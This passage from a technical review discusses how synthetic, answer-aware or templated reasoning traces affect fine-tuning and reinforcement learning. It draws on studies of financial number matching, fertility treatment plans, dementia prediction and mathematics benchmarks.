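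With these weights, a step the engine couldn't run can score 7, while one it ran can score as little as 3, so the language model's rating counts for more than the engine's result.

The engine often can't run a step. With Llama-3.1-8B, it ran 82.7% of the steps on ProntoQA, a set of formal logic problems, but only 24.4% on StrategyQA, whose questions depend on everyday knowledge. Yang and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset. Most of the ProntoQA failures came from bad translation into logic, while 80% of the StrategyQA failures came from facts or rules too complicated or badly formed to translate.

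They also repeated the experiment without the engine, and accuracy fell by about 0.6 points, averaged over their three models and six datasets. The full method beat the strongest competing method by about 2.7 points, so most of that advantage must come from other parts of the method.

A successful run shows only that the conclusion follows from the stated facts and rule. The engine does not check the facts, so in the BHP trace it would accept the incorrect statement "the financial year ends on 31 December".

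### What the choice of examples does

Anyone who prompts a model to fill a template has to choose some examples. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Liu, Long and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning behind the treatment plan in each of 200 patient records from a fertility clinic in Chengdu. They gave the model the doctors' actual plan, so the traces are answer-aware.

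Every record went through three prompts. The first had only instructions. The second added five randomly chosen cases, all ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or a short version of it, with brief expert reasoning. The third added six cases that physicians picked to cover the main kinds of treatment, with carefully written reasoning for every step.

Two reproductive physicians, each with more than ten years' experience, rated all 600 traces from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The table gives the mean scores.

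| Examples in the prompt | Logic and clarity | Use of key information | Clinical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 4.30 | 3.85 |
| Five random | 4.31 | 4.42 | 3.91 |
| Six chosen by physicians | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.18 |

The chosen examples beat both alternatives by a statistically significant margin on every measure. Compared with no examples, random examples produced small but significant gains in logic and in use of information, but no significant difference in clinical accuracy, which matters most. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that poor examples are no better than none is therefore a little too strong.

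The chosen examples were both more varied and more thorough than the random ones, so the overall scores don't show which difference mattered more. The results by treatment type suggest it was thoroughness. For IVF patients, the random examples were relevant but brief, and they barely raised clinical accuracy, from 3.88 to 3.90. The chosen examples raised it to 4.20. For patients who needed genetic testing of embryos, only the chosen set included a relevant example, yet its lead over the random set was 0.32 points, about the same as the 0.30 for IVF patients. The genetic testing group had only 22 patients, though.

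In one case, both partners carried a harmful variant of the same gene, and an earlier pregnancy had ended because the fetus inherited two copies. They needed genetic testing of embryos, which requires injecting a single sperm into each egg so that stray DNA doesn't contaminate the test. When given no examples or randomly chosen ones, the model correctly explained why they needed testing. But it then wrongly reasoned that conventional IVF would do because the man's semen was normal, which sounds sensible to a layperson.

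The same group later applied the method to a dataset of 8,201 records in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2026). Liu, Long and colleagues judged that writing thousands of traces by hand would take too long and cost too much, so they generated them from six curated examples. The traces had four parts, covering the diagnosis, the choice of treatment, the drug protocol and the starting dose.

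Specialists who reviewed the fine-tuned model's output on 100 test cases found clinically unsupported content in 18.5% of its answers. The rate was 15% for a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The study doesn't link these errors to the training traces, and they could have other sources, such as GPT-4o's translation of the patients' histories from Chinese before anyone filled in the template slots.

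### Checking the data

A program can check many slot values against the source. For the BHP trace, it can confirm that 1,257,674 is in the row and column named in step 1, and that the paragraph contains the date in step 2. Tables often allow arithmetic checks as well. The 2024 treasury shares and the shares held by the public should add up to the closing number, and 1,257,674 plus 5,070,273,143 does equal 5,071,530,817. The cover of BHP's US filing gives the same total. These checks don't confirm step 3, which still requires reading.

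The next check is to compare each trace's final answer with the known label and drop the traces that got it wrong. Yang and colleagues did this. Choi and colleagues checked the length and format of each trace, but not whether its answer was right, and discarded a question if it still failed after five retries.

Skipping the check may do less harm than it seems if reinforcement learning follows. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite a quarter of a set of 1,000 traces to reach wrong conclusions. These errors lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by about 2 points after fine-tuning, but the loss disappeared after reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to stop at fine-tuning has more reason to filter the traces.

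A filter that checks only the final answer will let some bad traces through. Suppose the annotating model wrongly assumes that BHP's financial year ends in December. For the original pair, it would compare December 2024 with June 2024 and answer "not equivalent", which is wrong, so the filter would reject the trace. For the near miss, it would compare December 2023 with June 2024 and again answer "not equivalent". This time the answer is correct, so the trace would enter the training set with the false date in it.

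Filtering also removes hard cases more often than easy ones, so it is worth counting the traces lost from each category and sending some rejected cases to an expert instead of leaving them out.

Choi and colleagues removed identical and nearly identical questions, measuring similarity by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. They also counted how often each trace reused the same connector. In templated data the fixed sentences repeat by design, so a count of repetition should cover only the slots. Pang and colleagues drew 110,000 number pairs from 544 annual reports, about 200 per report, so the same tables must recur often. All pairs from one report should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a model could do well on the test by remembering the table.

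The set also needs enough negative cases, including some with matching digits, and cases that nobody can decide. One borderline case is in the BHP table, which gives 5,065,820,556 as both the closing number of shares for 2023 and the opening number for 2024. These could count as one fact or two, depending on whether the end of one year and the start of the next are the same moment. The template's author has to make a rule for this, or annotators will label it inconsistently.

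BHP's *Total Voting Rights* (2025), a stock exchange notice, states that the company had no ordinary shares "held in Treasury" at 30 April 2025. The annual report had listed more than a million treasury shares ten months earlier. The company may have used them up, or the two documents may define the term differently, since the annual report's table connects its treasury shares with employee share plans. From these two documents alone, a reader can tell that the dates differ but not whether the figures measure the same quantity, so the right entry for the quantity is "cannot tell".

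Finally, experts should read a sample of the traces. Liu and colleagues' physicians first scored ten cases together to agree on the standard, then worked separately, with the traces in random order. A language model may not be an adequate substitute for experts. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the fertility traces with the physicians' criteria, it gave all three prompts averages between 3.96 and 4.00 and missed the differences that the physicians saw.

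The sample has to be fairly large. If an expert finds no errors in 100 randomly chosen traces, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 bad traces in a set of 10,000. Rare cases need a separate sample. Only 11 of the 8,201 fertility records involved sperm injection with donor sperm, and a random sample of 100 would most likely contain none of them.

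## Whether the trace writer knew the answer, and which comes first

A template slot such as "relevant facts" lets the writer choose which facts to include, and a writer who knows the answer will choose differently from one who doesn't. Suppose a patient's record shows high blood pressure and a good memory score. A writer who knows the patient later developed dementia will mention the blood pressure, and one who knows the patient stayed well will mention the memory score. Both traces are true and neither states the outcome, but a reader who has seen a few of them can tell the outcome from which fact the writer included.

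A model trained on a trace followed by an answer learns p(trace | case) and p(answer | case, trace), the two parts of the training objective. If the training traces reveal the answer, the model can estimate p(answer | case, trace) almost exactly from the trace, without learning what in the case predicts the outcome. When the model is used, it has to write the trace from the case alone, and it then gives whatever answer matches that trace.

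An invented example shows the problem. Of 200 patients, all with high blood pressure and a good memory score, 100 also have diabetes. Dementia develops in 40 of the patients with diabetes and 10 of those without it. The trace writer knows the outcomes and picks the facts as described above.

A model trained on labels alone learns risks of 40% and 10%, so it ranks every patient with diabetes above every patient without it. A model trained on traces followed by labels learns to write the blood-pressure trace for 40% of the patients with diabetes and 10% of the others. It predicts dementia after that trace and good health after the memory-score trace, both with near certainty. Each patient's score therefore depends on which trace the model happened to write. The result is even worse if the software always picks the most likely wording. The memory-score trace is more common in both groups, so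 the model writes it for everyone and all 200 patients get the same score.

The usual measure of such rankings is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person who fell ill has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the label-only model gets 0.70, the trace-first model gets 0.56, and always picking the most likely wording gives 0.50.

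The loss should be smaller in practice, because real traces usually give only partial hints and a real model can still look back at the record. Averaging the scores over many traces per patient would also recover the 40% and the 10%, but would take many times as much computation.

### Predicting dementia from health records

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a real version of this problem. Its models predict whether a person will be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. The data cover 42,566 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 8,802 of them developed dementia. Each record lists the person's diagnoses, cognitive test results and lifestyle factors, with their age at each. For people who developed dementia, the record stops at least a year before that diagnosis.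 There are 1,167 possible entries, but the average record has only 17.7.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote the training traces from the record and the correct label. The researchers asked it to explain how the record could plausibly precede the disease for people who developed dementia, and why the record lacked strong signs for everyone else. The free version is a paragraph of six to eight sentences. The stepwise version follows a short template: identify the relevant events, weigh the risk, and reach a conclusion that matches the label.

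The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the more reasoning-oriented Qwen3-8B, to produce either the label alone or a trace followed by the label. They trained 72 models in total, using three training-set sizes and four learning rates. They ran each model with seven ways of picking tokens, for a total of 504 configurations, and tested every configuration on the same 853 cases.

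| Training output | Mean ROC-AUC | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 |
| Free trace, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 |
| Stepwise trace, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 |

The template gave no protection, probably because its first step still let a writer who knew the outcome choose the facts. More data didn't close the gap either. With ten times as many examples, the label-only mean rose from 0.707 to 0.771, while the free-trace models improved by only 0.030 and the stepwise models hardly at all.

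The errors look like those of a model that has learned to write convincing explanations. The best free-trace model wrongly flagged 86 healthy people and missed 112 future patients, compared with 26 and 98 for the best label-only model. It often treated high body weight, smoking or weak test scores as sufficient evidence of coming dementia. It also cleared people with diabetes, high blood pressure and depression because their records contained no dementia diagnosis. That absence is uninformative, because no record in this dataset can contain a dementia diagnosis before the person's first one. But a writer explaining why someone stayed healthy would be likely to mention it.

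Su and colleagues then kept the free traces and moved the label in front of them. The table gives ROC-AUC for each model.

| Training output | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Trace, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then trace | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Putting the label first restored the performance of both models. The slight lead over label-only training may be noise, since there were only 853 test cases. The size of the harm from putting the trace first is also uncertain, because the loss in this test was 0.04 to 0.10 instead of 0.13. A trace-first model scored 0.738 here, which is higher than the best trace-first result in the whole sweep, so the set-up must have differed.

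The researchers had a clinical expert rate a sample of the traces, because poor traces could have explained the result. Average scores for logic, medical correctness, relevance and fidelity to the record ranged from 7.00 to 8.67, apparently out of 10. But ratings like these can't detect the problem, because both kinds of trace in the invented example would also score well.

Su and colleagues also tried the traces as examples in a prompt, without training the model. Five worked cases, each with a record, a trace and a probability, raised the mean ROC-AUC to 0.648, from 0.563 for a prompt that only asked for reasoning. They take this as evidence that the traces contain useful information. But they didn't try the same five cases without traces, so the records and probabilities alone may account for the gain.

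A check on cardiovascular disease found a difference in the same direction, with 0.669 for labels only and 0.632 for a free trace first. The check used one model, 1,533 training records and one training run per format, so a gap this small could be due to chance. The trace-first model also flagged more of the 171 people who fell ill, about 21 compared with 5.

### Is the known answer to blame?

Su and colleagues give much the same explanation as the invented example. The writer of the training traces knew the label, but at test time the model bases its prediction on its own trace, which may be wrong. The label-first result fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) attributes the harm to small models' mistakes, since a minor error or even some irrelevant content in a trace can lead to a wrong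 answer. That would happen no matter who wrote the training traces. To separate the two explanations, Su and colleagues would have needed models trained on traces whose writers didn't know the answer, which they didn't have.

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did train on such traces, though with models that are now very old. GPT-3.5 wrote traces without seeing the answer, and the researchers kept the traces that reached the correct answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 examples for each of 18 tasks and took a majority vote over ten outputs per question. Training with a trace before the answer raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. The gains tended to be larger on harder tasks. Hiding the answer from the writer therefore does not by itself make traces helpful for every task.

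Length may be part of the reason. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained models on Chinese-language tasks such as detecting an author's stance. All their traces were answer-aware. The table gives average scores on five tasks for models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

| Training method | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
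|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Trace, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then trace | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label and trace with separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Here even the label-first models did worse than the label-only ones. A misleading trace can't be the cause, because these models give the label before writing anything else. Shi and colleagues attribute the result to the training loss, which averages over all tokens, so a label of a few tokens contributes little when the trace is long. Their own method, Align, trains the model to produce the label and the trace as separate outputs, averages the loss for each and adds the two averages. It was the only method that beat label-only training at every size.

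This can't be the main cause in the dementia study, where the label-first models trained on the same long traces and still matched the label-only ones. But the table suggests that the study's results might differ with larger models. Putting the trace first lowered scores by 12 points in the smallest model in the table and by 4 in the largest, and Su and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

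The best evidence that a known answer does harm by itself comes from mathematics. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that it did a lot of harm, even though little might be expected when the question determines the answer. In CoTemp QA, for example, a program copied the relevant fact from the answer key, but a model can still learn to find that fact from the dates. Lee, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 problems under two conditions. In one it saw only the problem. In the other it also saw the answer and was asked for reasoning that led to it. They kept only correct traces in both conditions and fine-tuned the same model on each set.

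On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model scored 95.1% after training on traces written without the answer, almost the same as before training. After training on traces written with the answer, it scored 78.9%. On the harder AIME problems, the gap was 27.2 points. The traces written with the answer were shorter, but the model still scored 95.0% when the traces written without it were cut to the same length, so length didn't cause the drop.

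The instruction given to the trace writer mattered more than whether it saw the answer. When the researchers showed it the answer but told it to derive the result first and reveal the answer only at the end, the model trained on its traces scored 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, the trained model scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the damage seems to come from asking a model to argue towards a conclusion, as Su and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to do.

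Lee and colleagues found no penalty on two multiple-choice tests and conclude that the harm is confined to tasks that need a derivation. But the models in those tests had trained on mathematical traces, so the result shows only that bad mathematical traces didn't harm multiple-choice answers. It provides little evidence about training on bad traces for multiple-choice questions, and so doesn't rule out harm from answer-aware traces in dementia prediction, which is a choice between two labels.

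Both causes probably contribute in the dementia study, in unknown shares. The task may also be unusually ill-suited to traces, because its signals are weak and spread over many features, while a short explanation has to pick a few. The problem might be smaller for a disease with one decisive early sign. Also, only one clinical expert judged the traces.

Su and colleagues also didn't apply reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Doing so could change the result, because the model would write its own traces during training, as it does in use. *GenCLS++* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved a text classifier from every starting point, including models fine-tuned with and without reasoning, although it seemed to teach the model that answering directly was enough. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports strong clinical reasoning on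 health records from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

*GLoC-EHR* (2026) combines the two stages for health records, with a teacher that knows the outcome writing the first traces and reinforcement learning following. An extra loss term measures how well the model predicts the outcome from the findings it cited, without the rest of the record or the prose. This penalises traces whose cited findings don't help predict the outcome.

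### Withholding the answer

The simplest remedy is to hide the answer from the trace writer and keep only the traces that reach it. Pang and colleagues hid the answer when they filled their templates. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the remedy prevented the entire loss without extra resources.

Withholding the answer from the trace writer leaves the developer without traces for the hardest cases. The usual fix, which *STaR* introduced, is to show the answer for those cases only. When Lee and colleagues added traces written this way until they made up 46% of the training set, the MATH-500 score fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, so leaving the failed problems out would have been better.

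For outcome prediction, however, the filter can bring the problem back. Suppose the writer in the invented example no longer knows who developed dementia, and so writes some traces of each kind for the patients with diabetes. A correctness filter then keeps only the blood-pressure traces for the 40 who fell ill and only the memory-score traces for the 60 who stayed well. The resulting training set is the same as before, because the filter uses the outcome even though the writer doesn't know it. This could also have affected some of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, where the right label is partly a matter of judgement.

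One solution might be to keep every trace, whatever it concludes, and attach the real outcome. The template would then have to list the evidence on both sides without giving a verdict, so that no trace contradicts its label. Better still, a rule could fill the slots, for example by always listing the most recent neurological, vascular and cognitive entries, so that the choice of facts doesn't depend on what happened to the patient.

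### Scanning for leaks

Some developers show the trace writer the answer but try to keep it out of the trace. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, trained models to estimate values from charts without printed numbers. They gave their teacher model the correct answer "for self-check only", told it never to quote or hint at that answer, and listed forbidden phrases such as "ground-truth". A program then discarded traces that had missing tags, gave a wrong final answer or mentioned the "original answer". The training set had 68,500 examples.

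One of their published samples suggests that such a scan can miss traces that rely on an answer the teacher was given. The task is to read the crop yield at one point on a chart. The trace places the point close to the 10-kilo mark, then somewhere between 10 and 15, and finally at 12. No step in the trace gives a reason to choose 12 over 11 or 13, but the teacher's prompt included 12 as the answer.

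Even so, fine-tuning on these traces raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 58.3% to 61.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 66.0%. Reinforcement learning without the traces reached 64.8%. Traces whose writer knew the answer can evidently be a useful starting point, at least when the base model is weak at the task.

Precautions against leaks seem necessary. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) describes a model that writes research ideas with a hidden guide in its prompt. Without precautions, all 50 sampled outputs revealed the guide. Several prompting strategies brought leaks close to zero. The researchers checked for leaks by searching for phrases such as "the rubric says" and reading all the samples themselves.

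But hiding the answer in the wording may make the reasoning depend on it more. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured this dependence as

$$\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid q,r_{<t})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid q,a,r_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

*H* is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and *r* with the subscript is the trace so far. The formula gives the average drop in uncertainty when the model can see the answer *a* as well as the question *q*. On the researchers' rescaled version of this measure, ordinary answer-aware traces scored 47.5. Telling the writer not to reveal the answer until the end raised the score to 52.5, even though these traces shared slightly fewer words with the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this effect to trying not to think of a white bear.

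Their alternative resembles a template. The writer first outlines abstract steps, such as planning, retrieval and inference, with descriptions like "calculate the ratio" but no values, and then writes the trace from the outline. This lowered the score to 33.3, and models trained on the resulting traces did better, but the method only partly solves the problem. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 before training, 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-aware traces, and 44.2% with the best version of the outline method. The training questions were general chat requests with little competition mathematics, which may explain part of the drop.

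Another approach is to look for the point where a trace first states the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) does this with a text search for whole-number answers and a second model for other kinds. In Lee and colleagues' data, 47% of the answer-aware traces stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of the others. Training only on traces that stated the answer early gave 64.2% on MATH-500. Cutting only the line that first stated the answer raised this to 88.8%.

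A search like this can find a stated answer, such as the conclusion in the last step of the stepwise dementia traces, but not a leak in the choice of facts. A simple classifier can detect that kind of leak, because a trace written from the record alone can't contain more information about the outcome than the record does. If the classifier predicts the label much better from the training traces than any model can from the records, the traces leak. In the invented example, the ROC-AUC would be 1.0 from the traces and 0.70 from the records.

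### Putting the label first

When the label comes first, a bad trace can't affect it. The software can also stop after the label, which saves most of the computation. Several studies support this order for classification. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) found that student models did better with the trace after the label than before it. *GenCLS++* found the same when sorting edits to a text by their purpose, a task chosen because it needs more reasoning than most classification. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) also uses this order in prompting, asking models to answer immediately and then justify the answer.

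The trace in these models seems to help by pointing the model to the relevant parts of the input. It doesn't act as reasoning, even in training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers shuffled the words of the traces and kept most of the benefit, so the order of the argument matters little. A few words that connected the input to the label worked as well as the full trace.

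A developer who puts the answer first should call the text that follows an explanation. The model has already given its answer, so it will justify a wrong label as readily as a right one, and a doctor who reads the text learns little about whether to trust the prediction. Training on labels alone would avoid this false reassurance, but *TLRD* (2026) found that it almost destroys a model's ability to explain its answers.

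Answering first also rules out any task where the model needs the intermediate steps to get the answer. In the BHP example, the model would have to decide whether the two share counts match before writing that the company's financial year ends in June.

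## What fine-tuning on templated traces teaches

When the trace comes first, very little of the text a model trains on is the answer. Suppose a templated example for matching two numbers has 60 tokens after the question. The template's fixed wording takes up 45 of them, the slots 14, and the answer, "yes" or "no", just 1. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a token with a probability of 99% costs 0.01 and one with 50% costs 0.69. Fine-tuning lowers the total over all 60 tokens. With invented figures, the total might divide up like this at two points in training:

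| Part of the example | Tokens | Early loss per token | Share of early total | Later loss per token | Share of later total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | 45 | 2.0 | 76% | 0.01 | 6% |
| Slots | 14 | 2.0 | 24% | 0.5 | 90% |
| Answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6% | 0.3 | 4% |

The template's fixed wording accounts for most of the loss at first. It is also the easiest part to learn, because the same 45 tokens recur in every example, so the model learns it before it learns to fill the slots. As the total loss falls by 93%, the probability of the right answer rises only from 50% to 74%. A steep drop in the loss on templated data is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the task.

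The slot contents mostly determine the answer, so the answer's 4% share matters less than it might seem. In the near miss from the BHP report, the answer largely follows once the model has written "June 2023" for one figure and "June 2024" for the other. But the loss weighs all slot tokens equally, so copying the row heading "Treasury shares" counts as much as choosing the year, although only the year determines the answer here.

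Free-form traces show a milder version of the same imbalance. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of Qwen3-8B on traces from DeepSeek-R1. About 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 before fine-tuning, and about 75% did afterwards. Much of the remaining loss was on words that open a new line of thought, such as "Perhaps" and "Another". They also fine-tuned four models separately on each of two teachers' traces for the same problems. Every model performed worse when trained on the traces that gave the lower loss.

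Some developers change the loss to give the answer more weight. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses separate loss terms for the reasoning, the label and the fixed formatting, because it treats a wrong label as more serious than a flaw in the reasoning. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, added a second stage of training in which only the answer tokens count toward the loss. With Qwen3-8B-Base, this raised a combined score for accuracy and format from 0.80 to 0.84, though the extra training may account for some of the gain. Training on the answer tokens alone gave only 0.72. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that model kept to the required format 59% of the time, compared with almost 100% after ordinary fine-tuning.

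### What traces add to reinforcement learning

Pang and colleagues ran controlled experiments on number matching to find out which properties of the traces matter. They trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and tested it on 20,000 number pairs from annual reports, the kind of document in the training set, and 20,000 from prospectuses, which companies publish before listing on a stock exchange. The table gives F1 scores.

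| Training | Prospectuses | Annual reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 answers, no traces | 40.8 | 63.6 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 human traces | 55.7 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 71.5 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with parts of the traces as hints | 72.2 | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| 10,000 traces, then reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 83.2 | 78.4 |
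| 1,000 traces, then reinforcement learning | 72.1 | 82.3 | 77.2 |
| 1,000 traces, a quarter of them wrong, then reinforcement learning | 72.7 | 82.6 | 77.7 |

Fine-tuning alone did poorly. The model fine-tuned on 10,000 traces was right on 79.2% of the test pairs. Always answering "no" would have been right on about 76%, because the precision and recall that Pang and colleagues report imply that about 24% of the pairs match. The model had probably learned to write out the steps without being able to carry them out reliably.

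Pang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning pattern matters more than the number or quality of the traces. After reinforcement learning, models trained on a tenth of the traces scored only 1.2 points lower, and making a quarter of those traces wrong did not lower the score further. The number of traces mattered much more before reinforcement learning. F1 on annual reports was 59.4 with 10,000 traces and 49.1 with 1,000, and reinforcement learning cut this 10.3-point gap to 0.9. *Parrot Mind* (2023) had already proposed a similar idea, that language models generalise by learning a fixed template for each task and filling in the content.

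Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the performance, since it reaches 74.3 without any traces, and the traces add about four points. The traces help less on unfamiliar documents. On prospectuses, 10,000 traces add 2.1 points and 1,000 add only 0.6.

Even the four-point difference is uncertain. Pang and colleagues write that the run without traces used the set of 10,000 questions, but they mark the set of 100,000 in their results table. If they used the smaller set, some of the difference comes from the extra questions rather than the traces.

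The experiments with fewer or wrong traces also use the same pattern. A direct test of the pattern would compare 1,000 traces that follow this procedure with 1,000 that follow another or none. Pang and colleagues come closer to this test by comparing templated traces with a large model's free-form ones.

The damage to the incorrect traces was also not very severe. GPT-4.1 only had to reverse the final answer when it wrote them, so many of the earlier steps may have stayed correct.

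### How much of the benefit is format

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai trained OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, on traces that contained no useful procedure. Each trace was three lines long and gave the wrong result for a simple sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. They used as few as eight traces, then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

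| Before reinforcement learning | Solved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.0 |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7 |
| Eight correct sums | 60.9 |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.3 |

Eight wrong sums can teach a model to put its reasoning between tags and its answer after a marker, but not how to solve word problems. The format was probably what the model lacked. The grader accepted only answers that followed the marker, so the 35.0% figure may also exclude some correct answers that appeared elsewhere. When the model had 32 attempts at each question, reinforcement learning alone reached 80.1%, and no other starting point beat that by 10 points or more. The advantage of wrong sums over correct ones is probably noise.

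Misra and colleagues also built 360 damaged versions of the GSM8K solutions. They inserted one of six kinds of error, such as a wrong operator or an invented number, into 10% to 100% of the traces, and usually carried the error through the later steps. Average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.6% with clean traces to 13.8% when every trace was damaged. After reinforcement learning, the average was about 60% at every level of damage.

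Fine-tuning on traces with correct steps and a wrong answer harmed the models most, even more than fine-tuning on traces where both were wrong. The test grades only the answer, even though the answer makes up a tiny part of the training loss.

Given these results, some of Pang and colleagues' four points may also have come from format. Format probably explains less in their case, because Qwen3-8B already follows instructions much better than a small base model. The GSM8K experiments also covered only one model and one fairly easy kind of problem.

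### The words that decide an answer

Pang and colleagues looked for further evidence in the traces their trained models generated. They searched for decision points, which are words whose replacement would change the final answer. High uncertainty about the next word isn't enough to identify one, since a model may assign similar probabilities to "company" and "company's" when either leads to the same answer.

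The test for decision points starts with the five most uncertain positions in a trace. At each position, it substitutes each of the three most likely alternatives, and the model writes ten continuations from each substitute, or 150 per trace. If more than half of the continuations from any one substitute end in a different answer, the position counts as a decision point. In one example, the decision points included the choice of "2024" over "2023" and of "different" over "consistent".

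After both fine-tuning on traces and reinforcement learning, the model's common decision points included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating income". After reinforcement learning alone, they were more often general words such as "but", "if", "because" and "possible". Pang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned the task's own procedure from the traces.

Part of this difference would appear even if the model had learned only the template's wording. The template ends with a verdict, so replacing "different" with its opposite will usually reverse the answer. The researchers also compare how often each word is a decision point, apparently without adjusting for how often each model writes that word.

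Words such as "annual" and "operating income" are better evidence because they belong to the step that interprets the numbers. If changing one of them reverses the answer, the model must be using what it wrote in that step. But the test doesn't show that using the steps produced the extra four points, and a model that relied on general words did nearly as well.

### Wrong content and broken order

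The number-matching experiments changed the content of the traces but not the order of their steps. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed both content and order in free-form traces for difficult mathematics. They damaged 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview in different ways, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table gives the average score on four sets of competition problems.

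| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct and complete | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |
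| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the content of a trace's steps hardly matters compared with its structure. Heavily shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training. Models trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of their responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

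The effect of content is small relative to the full score but larger relative to the gain from training. Correct traces raised the score by 9.6 points, and traces with wrong answers raised it by 3.2 points less, a third of the gain. Shuffling a third of the steps lowered the score about as much as randomising 70% of the digits. When every digit was random, the score fell far below that of any model trained on disordered steps.

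The collapse is sudden because the right digit remains the most common one until all the digits are random. If a random 70% of digits are replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%, so a model that learns these frequencies will still prefer the right digit. When all the digits are random, every digit is equally likely, and the model can't learn to prefer the right one.

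This suggests fine-tuning tolerates random errors because they cancel out over many examples. Errors in templated traces are more likely to be systematic. If the model that fills the template treats every financial year as ending in December, every affected trace repeats that mistake, and the student model will learn it.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) offers another explanation for the good results with wrong answers, which is that model-written traces are closer to what the student would write itself. In its experiments, model-written traces with wrong answers could be better training data than correct human-written ones. QwQ and the student that Li and colleagues trained are both Qwen models, so even QwQ's wrong traces may have suited the student well. Shuffling the traces would make them less familiar to the student as well as less logical.

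A trace can also be in a coherent order without fitting the question. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models trained on whole traces swapped between unrelated problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. For a template, the safest inference is that order matters where one slot depends on another. The model can't usefully compare two dates before it has found both, but which one it finds first may not matter.

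The published version of Li and colleagues' study, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, dropped the original subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!"

### Teaching a model to check its work

On adaptive tasks, traces may have to teach how to search for a method. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

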